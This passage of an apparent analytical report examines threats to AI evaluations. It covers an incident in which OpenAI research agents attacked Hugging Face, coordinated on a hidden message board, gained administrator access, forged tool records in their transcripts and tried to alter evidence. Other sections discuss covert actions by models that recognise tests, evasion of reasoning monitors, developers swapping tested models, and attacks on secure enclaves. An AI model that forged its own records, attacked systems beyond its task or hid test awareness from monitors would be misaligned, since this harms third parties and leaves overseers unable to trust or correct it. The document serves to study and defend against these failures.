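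OpenAI then ran a simple keyword search for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators could identify the likely writer of 99 out of 100 random messages, though given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be as low as about 95%. Many transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, so the investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what happened on the board.

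The investigators found the false tool records only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would probably have published a report that treated the transcripts as accurate.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them, making about 139,000 estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack from day to day, though the order of some discoveries is uncertain.

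The investigators couldn't run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of experiment Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, in which Anthropic changed the evidence and restarted the model partway through an incident. The investigators therefore had to infer why the model acted as it did from what it had written at the time.

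Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. One agent described a malicious request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

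The investigators also could not fully verify the contents of the message board. By the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator access to the service that hosted the board, which would have made it fairly easy to delete or edit messages. The investigators think major changes are unlikely, because they saw agents try to alter messages but never saw them succeed. However, they had no transcripts from the final days, when the agents had the most power to make such changes.

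Despite these weaknesses, the existence of the message board, the attack and the false records is well established. The counts are probably about right. The claims about motive deserve more caution because they depend heavily on AI summaries.

### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had responded and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Fortune (2026) points out that the investigators also didn't cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the review period.

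OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the investigators to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. It also gave them comments on structure, emphasis and tone.

Critics say OpenAI imposed very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. Some want investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and would consider requiring this by law after serious incidents. The case for broader access became stronger in September, when Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose it.

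The investigators also have a reasonable case. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and provided more data when they questioned whether the first set was complete. They accepted no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, so readers can judge whether to worry about what is missing.

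Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relationships with developers, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this influenced some decisions in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The critics are right about OpenAI's own conduct, which the investigation's terms almost entirely excluded. But the findings about the agents seem fairly independent in practice, since they differ from OpenAI's account on both the motive and the records. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt it gave the agents. The investigators at least describe the prompt, in which OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw and said they would fail if they did anything else.

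Before the report came out, METR had urged companies to log incidents like this systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations where possible, or at least review them. Investigators already working inside the company could start without first negotiating terms.

### Reviewing transcripts that may be false

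The transcript reviews at CAISI and AISI work well when a model cheats openly, for example by downloading a solution file. But if the record falsely shows a plausible break-in instead, a careful reviewer will approve the result, and adding reviewers who read the same record won't help.

Transcript review also tends to underestimate how good models are at falsification, because it finds the clumsy attempts and misses the successful ones. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that the small tests they saw were far from a forgery that leaves no trace. If agents had progressed that far, they reason, some attempts of middling quality should have turned up, and none did. This argument is good for the agents in July, which were still inventing the technique and discussing it openly. It will be weaker for a later model that already knows the technique.

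The models' reasoning offers some protection, since the agents in July wrote openly about what they were doing and made little effort to alter that part of the record. A reviewer can check the reasoning against the recorded results for contradictions. But an evaluator with only black-box access may not receive the reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

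Evaluators can check a transcript by rerunning some of its commands in a clean environment. Repeating the steps that earned the pass is better than choosing commands at random, which would usually miss a small number of false entries. If 5 out of 1,000 entries were false, rerunning 20 random ones would have only about a 10% chance of including a false one. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator can run the model's attack against a fresh copy of the target that contains a new random flag. If the attack retrieves the new flag, the evaluator can confirm that it works without relying on the transcript.

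Repeating the attack shows that the solution is real, but not whether the model also attacked somebody else. To check that, the evaluator needs records from systems that the model can't alter, such as a separate machine that logs all network traffic. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools they use to observe models as critical security infrastructure. Signing each log entry and linking it to the previous one would reveal later changes, but it wouldn't reveal entries that were false from the start.

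In July, the victim, Hugging Face, had the most useful outside record. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software service and the account holding the agents' files. This evidence tied the agents to the attack without relying on their transcripts.

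## Tested models that differ from released ones, and results reported selectively

Accurate records and a sound scorer show how well a model did on a test. But the developer may release a different model from the one tested, or may have run the test many times and published only the result it preferred.

### How the wrong model gets tested

A developer can supply a version tuned for the test or update the model during testing. Its servers can also pass some requests to a weaker model when they are busy. The evaluator may do everything properly and still publish a score for a model that differs from the released one, or for a mixture of two models.

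Such swaps needn't be dishonest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give saving money and spreading the load across servers as the main reasons for them. A common substitute is a quantised model, a copy that stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. It often loses little ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a quantised copy scored 77.8%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from the same family, scored 62.8%.

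Evaluators encounter these problems in routine work. Brundage and colleagues report that companies swap in quantised or weaker models when overloaded, without telling the evaluator, and update models during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. Companies also add new reasoning settings without warning. Some software faults appear only after a test has run for hours, and very large, slow models can time out. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an evaluator can send in a given period, can be "crushingly low". Low limits prolong tests, which makes the other problems worse. For example, a company is more likely to update a model during a two-week test than during a two-day one.

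Most of this looks like operational trouble. But outsiders can do little to verify when a model has changed, so they often can't tell an accident from a deliberate swap.

Tests of agents are especially sensitive to occasional model swaps. If an agent calls the model 50 times during a task and each call has a 2% chance of going to a weaker model, about 64% of runs will include at least one answer from the weaker model.

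A developer has an incentive to submit its best version of a model for a mathematics test, but a weaker one for a test of whether the model could help make a weapon. The weaker version makes the released model look less dangerous than it is.

Even an unchanged model can behave differently in a product than through an API. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' health answers differed systematically between chatbots and APIs. Evaluators typically test through the API, while the public mostly uses the chatbot.

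### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a tested model that differed from the released one comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena's leaderboard was not the one that people could download. After questions from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons. It said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised version gave longer, more formatted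 answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

The leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta said it was trying out many versions, including this chat-optimised one, and denied training on test questions. But readers were not told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

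Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and had other complaints about Meta, so he was not a neutral witness, but the admission was damaging coming from a senior insider.

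Meta clearly chose to supply the customised version, but it is harder to establish whether the company meant to mislead anyone. Using different versions for different tests is misleading even if each label is accurate, because a reader who sees several good scores side by side will assume that one model achieved them all.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Developers could drop a variant without publishing its score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

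Choosing the highest-scoring of many equally good variants inflates the score through luck alone, as could happen on FrontierMath. If Φ(z) is the chance that one score is less than z standard errors above the true value, the chance that this holds for all N scores is Φ(z)^N. For 27 variants, that chance reaches one half at about z = 1.95, and the highest score is on average 2.0 standard errors too high.

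The table applies this to a 300-question test, and to an arena score with a standard error of 11 points.

| Equally good variants | Average luck of the best | Published score if the true score is 40% | Extra arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 42% | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 44% | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 46% | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 47% | 28 |

A developer that wanted its model to look safe could do the reverse and report only the lowest score. On a test of dangerous abilities, the lowest of 27 scores would average about 34%.

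The figure of 11 arena points comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points (roughly two standard errors), and four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

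Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that noise.

Arena has a stronger case against the study's simulations. In one place, Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants; in another, they give about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum score. Arena also objects that the gain depends on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ.

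Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The top score among 50 equally good variants is about 2.25 standard errors too high, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. The same arithmetic therefore produces both 11 points and 22. The gain is larger if a developer chooses after fewer votes, because the scores are noisier.

Voting also continues after release. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 20 points too high, another 3,000 will bring the combined error down to about 10. For developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. A score on a fixed set of private questions isn't corrected this way, so the evaluator would have to run the chosen version again on new questions and publish that result instead.

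Fresh votes don't remove real differences between variants. Arena considers it good if private testing helps a developer find its best model, and says any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. That is reasonable if the developer then releases the winning variant, but Meta didn't release the customised Maverick.

Private testing also gives a developer more of the visitors' prompts. The share Cohere collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues separately trained a model on data that was 70% from the arena, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

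Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Publishing every score seems the more important change, because readers need to know that a developer tested 27 versions to allow for the luck in its best score.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Asking a model to identify itself is an unreliable way to detect a swap. Cai and colleagues found that models at best named their family, and gave reliable details of their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. Models also usually followed a hidden instruction to claim another identity.

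Statistical tests compare answers instead. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the supplied model and to a reference model it trusts, collects several answers from each, and measures how far apart the two sets are. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two separate answers from the reference model, and y and y′ are two from the supplied model. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average over many pairs. The first term is the average similarity between two of the reference model's answers, and the second is the same average for the supplied model. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between an answer from one model and an answer from the other. If the two models are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

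Suppose the prompt is to name a colour, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reference model answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the supplied model gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two supplied answers match with probability 0.5, as do a reference answer and a supplied answer. The result is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

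With real samples, the estimated distance is rarely zero, even for identical models, so the evaluator needs a threshold. The evaluator can set it by pooling all the answers, shuffling them into two random groups and recalculating the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. This shows how large the distance gets by chance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the evaluator rejects the claim that the models are the same, and accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest company. The evaluator can also draw pairs of samples from the reference model alone, which requires more sampling but can make the test more sensitive.

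### The 2024 audit of hosted Llama models

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this test to companies that host open-weight models. The paper's kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment. In trials with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It also had a better than even chance of detecting a little extra training, even when that training was on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

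In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 services from nine companies that offered four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They flagged a service only if it differed from Meta's published weights at both of two accepted levels of precision. They flagged eleven, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

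A failure shows that a service gave different answers, but not that the company was cheating. The company might have quantised the model, added a watermark or mishandled a setting. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his connection and says the team did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

Because these were open-weight models, the researchers had an independent reference. An evaluator of a closed model usually has only what the developer supplies, but can still save the model's answers during the test and compare them with those of the public version after release. This comparison could have exposed the difference between the two versions of Maverick. It works less well when the tested version has no safeguards, because that version is expected to differ from the public one.

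### Where identity tests fail

A company can hide a swap simply by sending a random fraction ε of requests to the substitute model. MMD² then shrinks to ε² times its value for a full swap. At 20%, it falls to 4% of that value, and the evaluator needs roughly 25 times as many answers to have the same chance of detecting the swap. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of a quantised copy, the test flagged a swap about 5% of the time, no more often than it would if no answers had been replaced.

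Later work treats this as a separate problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to estimate the fraction of requests that are diverted and to identify the substitute model from a list of candidates. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes low fractions as both the hard case and the economically relevant one, because most answers are still genuine while the company saves money.

Small changes are also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues found that the test detected quantised copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Text classifiers, which had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, did no better than guessing. Such changes may barely affect scores on a test of general knowledge, but they could affect how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests.

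A dishonest company may recognise the check, because customers rarely send the same 25 prompts ten times each, and answer those requests with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that is harder to spot. It takes one answer to each prompt from the company and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the company's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. However, *DiFR* (2025) points out that this method and Gao's both compare overall patterns of answers, so neither can verify an individual run.

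When an evaluator tests an unreleased model, the developer can recognize the evaluator's requests even if the prompts are disguised, because it issued the API key. The developer could send all requests from that key to a special version of the model. To catch this, the evaluator would have to save the model's answers and compare them after release with answers from an ordinary customer's account.

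Honest companies can fail the tests too. Cai and colleagues note that even a reputable host can look quite different from the reference because it runs the model with different software. *API-TAIL* therefore requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest service it evaluates, rather than on average. Companies also add hidden instructions to conversations, which change the wording of the answers, so *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools an agent chooses rather than to the wording, with a kernel much like the one in the colour example.

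*KBF* (2026) fingerprints each model by the limits of its knowledge. The method detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though 16 controls are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. It also treats the developer's official API as the trusted reference, so it can't help when the developer is suspected of the substitution.

Log-probabilities are stronger evidence than text of which model is running, but testers can get them only if the company provides them. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic's returned none. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined adversary, and see more promise in hardware that can prove which model it is running.

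### Catching accidental changes

Evaluators have a better chance of catching accidental changes if they keep the right records. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that the model behind the name "gpt-4.1" had changed between two audits, but could not explain why, because the 2025 records didn't include which model had answered. Claude's results also changed within five weeks, but there were too few repeat runs to tell a real change from noise.

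*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) recommends recording the model name returned with every response. A name that includes a date keeps pointing to the same version, while a company can redirect or retire an undated name. This record only helps with updates a company makes openly, since a company that swaps models secretly can return any name. The study also found that half of the platforms it checked gave no information about their rate limits, so customers couldn't see how busy those platforms were.

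An evaluator can also send the same small set of prompts at the start, middle and end of a test, and use the first set of answers as the reference. If the middle answers match but the last ones don't, the evaluator knows roughly which runs to repeat. It has to send the prompts at busy times as well as quiet ones, or it will miss a substitute model that answers only under load.

The published report should let readers check for these problems. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends reporting the model version and settings, the date of access, the number of queries allowed and any excluded cases, partly to guard against silent updates and selective reporting. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators also need continued access to the same version after newer ones replace it. Others can then repeat the test, and the developer has less scope to publish only its best runs.

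### What a written assurance adds

Only the developer knows some of the relevant facts, such as which weights it used to answer each request and how many other versions it tested. Evaluators can ask for these facts in writing. According to Brundage and colleagues, the few evaluations with deeper access have already included private statements from companies about specific claims.

The wording of a developer's assurance matters because Meta could truthfully have said that it had supplied an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, but not that it had supplied the same weights it was releasing. In a good assurance, the developer would identify the weights by a cryptographic hash, give their precision, and list every difference between the tested version and the planned release. The developer would also state whether requests could go to another model under load, and disclose all its earlier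 runs of the same test, including those with poor results.

Before the company can responsibly sign such a statement, somebody there has to ask the engineers how the servers handle busy periods. Asking could by itself prevent many accidental swaps. The statement also gives a whistleblower or regulator a specific claim to check, as a written promise not to train on the test does. An investigator with access to the stored weights could check them against the hash.

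The hash identifies a file, but doesn't show whether that file was used to answer the evaluator's questions. The person who signs may not know about an automatic fallback, and a dishonest developer can lie. Identity tests also can't reveal how many unfavourable runs the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues warn that even financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They conclude that auditors should either say openly which kinds of deception they haven't ruled out, or get unusually deep access, test much harder and be backed by strong penalties. An evaluator that has only the developer's word for the model's identity should say so next to the score.

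## Secure hardware and restricted interfaces for access to model internals

Evaluators can't answer some questions about a model from its outputs alone, even when the developer supplies the right model and reports every run. For example, a model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators may soon be unable to check for deception rigorously unless they can see and change a model's internal state. Developers rarely allow this because a model's internals can reveal its weights and other trade secrets. Several groups are trying to resolve this conflict with hardware that hides each side's material from the other.

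### What a model's answers leave out

A model's reasoning sometimes includes remarks that it seems to be in a test. In a project that Apollo ran with OpenAI, removing such remarks from o3's reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

This experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, but it didn't require access to activations. The argument for that access is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, partly with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. It found unspoken signs of test awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for spoken ones. The 6.5% is an estimate, since a probe may respond to something that only resembles test awareness.

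Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is better evidence than the probe results alone, because it suggests that the patterns affect what the models do.

Developers ran all these experiments or took part in them. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get a model's activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect that it recognises tests or hides its abilities. Apollo thinks outside evaluators should also get any form of access that the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

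Apollo would benefit from wider access, but the request for equal access seems fair. When a developer bases a safety claim on activations, an evaluator who sees only text has to take the claim on trust.

### Why developers refuse

In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) give the risk of leaking the weights or architecture as the main reason for restricting access to model internals. They write for Tinfoil, which sells protected computing. Even the size of the weights can be sensitive, because competitors can use it to estimate how large the model is.

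Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards for deeper access take staff time, and that a developer may have nobody experienced in setting them up. They also mention that a company's reputation could suffer if evaluators find something alarming and it becomes public. This is a weaker reason to limit access, since the purpose of the test is to find such things.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, therefore slightly overstates the restriction when it says that developers will not grant access to internals.

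Evaluators also have confidential information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly.

### Interfaces that return only permitted results

A developer can let evaluators do more than send prompts while keeping the weights on its own servers. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises tests could send 500 prompts that look like tests and 500 that look like ordinary use. The developer's server would run the model on them, record the activations, train a probe on half of the prompts and return the probe's accuracy on the other half. The evaluator would learn whether the model's internal state distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, without receiving any activations.

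This protects the developer well but does little for the evaluator. The developer sees the prompts and runs the analysis, so it could learn what the test contains or return a false number. The evaluator can also make only the kinds of request that the interface supports, and surprising results often require follow-up requests that nobody planned for.

*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a forum post, discusses a more flexible option: a trusted language model examines both sides' material inside a protected machine and releases only what they have agreed to release. This could handle questions that are hard to write as a formal computation. But the AI agents that read transcripts for the investigators at OpenAI made mistakes that took time to find, and finding them would be even harder if nobody could see the underlying material.

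### From loading the software to exporting a result

Confidential computing runs software in a hardware-protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the chip designers that have built or announced versions of it. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software is running in the enclave.

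1. Load: a server starts an enclave with software that both sides have agreed on. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
2. Measure: each layer of the software computes a cryptographic hash of the next layer before handing over control. A change to even one line of code produces a different hash.
3. Sign: the chip signs a report of the hashes, using a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started.
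4. Verify: each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also supplies a random number that the report must include, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
5. Release the key: the developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the enclave, along with a decryption key that only this enclave can unlock. The evaluator does the same with its questions.
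6. Run: the enclave decrypts both and carries out the test.
7. Export: the enclave sends the approved results to whoever is entitled to them, then shuts down and destroys its temporary key.

The hashes are useful only if each side knows which software they stand for. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to build the software from public code so that anyone can rebuild it and get exactly the same file. A single honest person can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash. Chip makers don't publish the code for the lowest layers, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer for those layers.

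Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the agreed software lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator can change the program after the chip has signed the report. Trask and colleagues give this example, yet they later speculate that an enclave would halt immediately if a model under test altered its own sandbox. The hashes describe the software as it loads, so detecting a later change would require a further check.

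Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. Trask and colleagues suggest allowing this if the hidden parts use only an approved list of operations that can't send anything over a network, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side then knows, without reading the other's hidden code, that it can't contact the outside world.

### A prototype and a trial without secrets

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed mainly to make scores verifiable. An enclave runs the evaluator's test on the developer's model and publishes a single overall score, with signed hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When the public later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and signs each answer. The hardware thus links each answer to the audited weights, which a developer's written assurance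 can't do.

The team built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon enclaves that had no GPU, the chip that normally runs AI models. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (words or word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives an increase of 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of using a CPU outside the enclave.

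To save memory, the design lets a developer audit a quantised copy and release the full model, with proof that the copy came from the original but not that the two behave alike. The quantised copy scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, while the full-precision model scored 58.9% on the GPU, although the two runs also used different context lengths.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial that concentrated on the procedure. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, worked on it with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic provided a model, and AISI provided biology questions and the code to run them. Each side could approve or refuse every computation. The test took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave.

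According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, rather than the frontier model its description suggests, and the questions came from a public dataset. Trask and colleagues add that there were only five questions. Neither side had a secret to protect, so the trial is weak evidence that a developer would put an unreleased model into such a system.

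### The 2026 proposal for access to internals

Attestable Audits returns only a score, which is not enough for an evaluator to find out why a model behaves as it does. The more ambitious ICML proposal is meant to help evaluators find suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried but failed to remove completely.

Under the proposal, the model runs in protected hardware, and evaluators use a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" to request information about the model's internals without receiving the raw weights. The output then passes through a controlled export stage, which limits the risk of someone extracting the model. A common standard could also save each developer and evaluator from negotiating their own set of tools.

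McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a similar design from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, with examples of what evaluators might request. Evaluators could record activations, steer the model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, and see which of its specialised parts handled a prompt. They could also get input gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the input changed slightly.

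The ICML proposal includes a formal threat model, which specifies what an attacker can and can't do. Any limit the proposal sets on extraction holds only if the chip protects the secret data it holds and the interface has no bug that returns more than it should. The export stage must also cover every way out of the enclave, including error messages and response times, since both can leak information.

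An interface that limits extraction also might not give evaluators enough information to find a suppressed ability. The proposal acknowledges that somebody still has to build the interface and test it in practice, and recommends starting with a small pilot facility.

Pour Demain has since tested part of its design. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in enclaves on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and read its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from AISI. The test showed that tools for studying internals can work on a large model inside protected hardware. It couldn't show whether a developer would trust the export controls with a secret model, because GLM-5.1's weights were already public.

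### How much data may leave

A daily export limit can stop the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A terabyte of weights would take about 27 years to export at 100 megabytes a day, or 100 days at 10 gigabytes a day.

Few evaluations last 100 days, but a thief could take less time by stealing a quantised copy of the model. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a copy with 4 bits per weight takes up only 250 gigabytes, and such copies often lose little ability. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could extract the whole copy in 25 days, within the roughly four weeks that Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have. At 100 megabytes a day, it would still take almost seven years.

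The limit has to apply to the combined exports of everyone with access, because ten accomplices who could each export 100 megabytes a day would need about eight months to export the same copy.

The lower limit of 100 megabytes a day looks workable if evaluators do their analysis inside the enclave. Suppose a model has 100 layers with 10,000 activations each, and each activation is stored in two bytes. Every token would produce two megabytes of activations, so the limit would cover 50 tokens, about a short paragraph. A trained probe for one layer would take up about 20 kilobytes. The evaluator could therefore export thousands of probes a day, but not enough raw activations to train them outside the enclave.

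### Secrets that fit under the limit

Many useful secrets are much smaller than the weights. The number of layers in a model, for example, fits in a byte or two. An evaluator who receives the complete activations of one layer can count them and learn the layer's width, which is part of the architecture.

Gradients can reveal a model's weights. Suppose a very simple model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Its input gradient, which measures how much y changes with each input, is exactly (w₁, w₂), so a single request for the gradient reveals the whole model. Real models have many layers between the input and the output, which makes the weights much harder to recover, but each gradient still contains some information about them.

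The evaluator's secrets are also small. A test of 300 questions with 1,000 characters each takes up 300 kilobytes, or 0.3% of a daily limit of 100 megabytes. A dishonest developer could write hidden code that uses only approved operations to conceal parts of the questions in an approved result. For example, an accuracy figure with 12 decimal places can hold about eight letters. Rounding the figure to a whole percentage removes almost all of that capacity.

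An export stage needs rules about the kind and precision of each result as well as its size. Strict rules will sometimes hinder honest work, because an evaluator may need precise numbers to detect a small effect.

### Physical attacks on protected chips

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that defeat these protections using a small device attached to a server's memory. The device for one of them, Battering RAM, costs less than 50 euros, according to the team's university, KU Leuven. Battering RAM and a second attack, WireTap, worked only against an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, works against the newer type and affects the latest protected systems from Intel and AMD.

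TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack. SecurityWeek reports that it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the protected CPU. In an evaluation, someone who can forge an attestation report could persuade a developer to send its model weights to an unprotected machine.

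Intel (2025) replied that its product is still not meant to resist such physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no fix, and that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, though these are likely to be expensive.

The makers' position is consistent, but it leaves out a threat that many customers care about. Schneier on Security objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against this kind of access. A company that rents a cloud server uses an enclave largely because someone else has physical access to the machine.

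A year after the attacks, Trask and colleagues still state that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. They argue that recovering it would require the provider and the chip maker to collude. TEE.fail is a good reason to doubt this, since a cloud provider has the physical access and operating system control that the attack requires.

Who houses the server therefore matters. A dishonest developer could attack a server in its own data centre to read the test questions, and a dishonest evaluator that housed the server could try to steal the weights. A third party could house it, but both sides would have to trust that party. The ICML proposal describes three arrangements that distribute this trust differently, so a developer can choose one it accepts.

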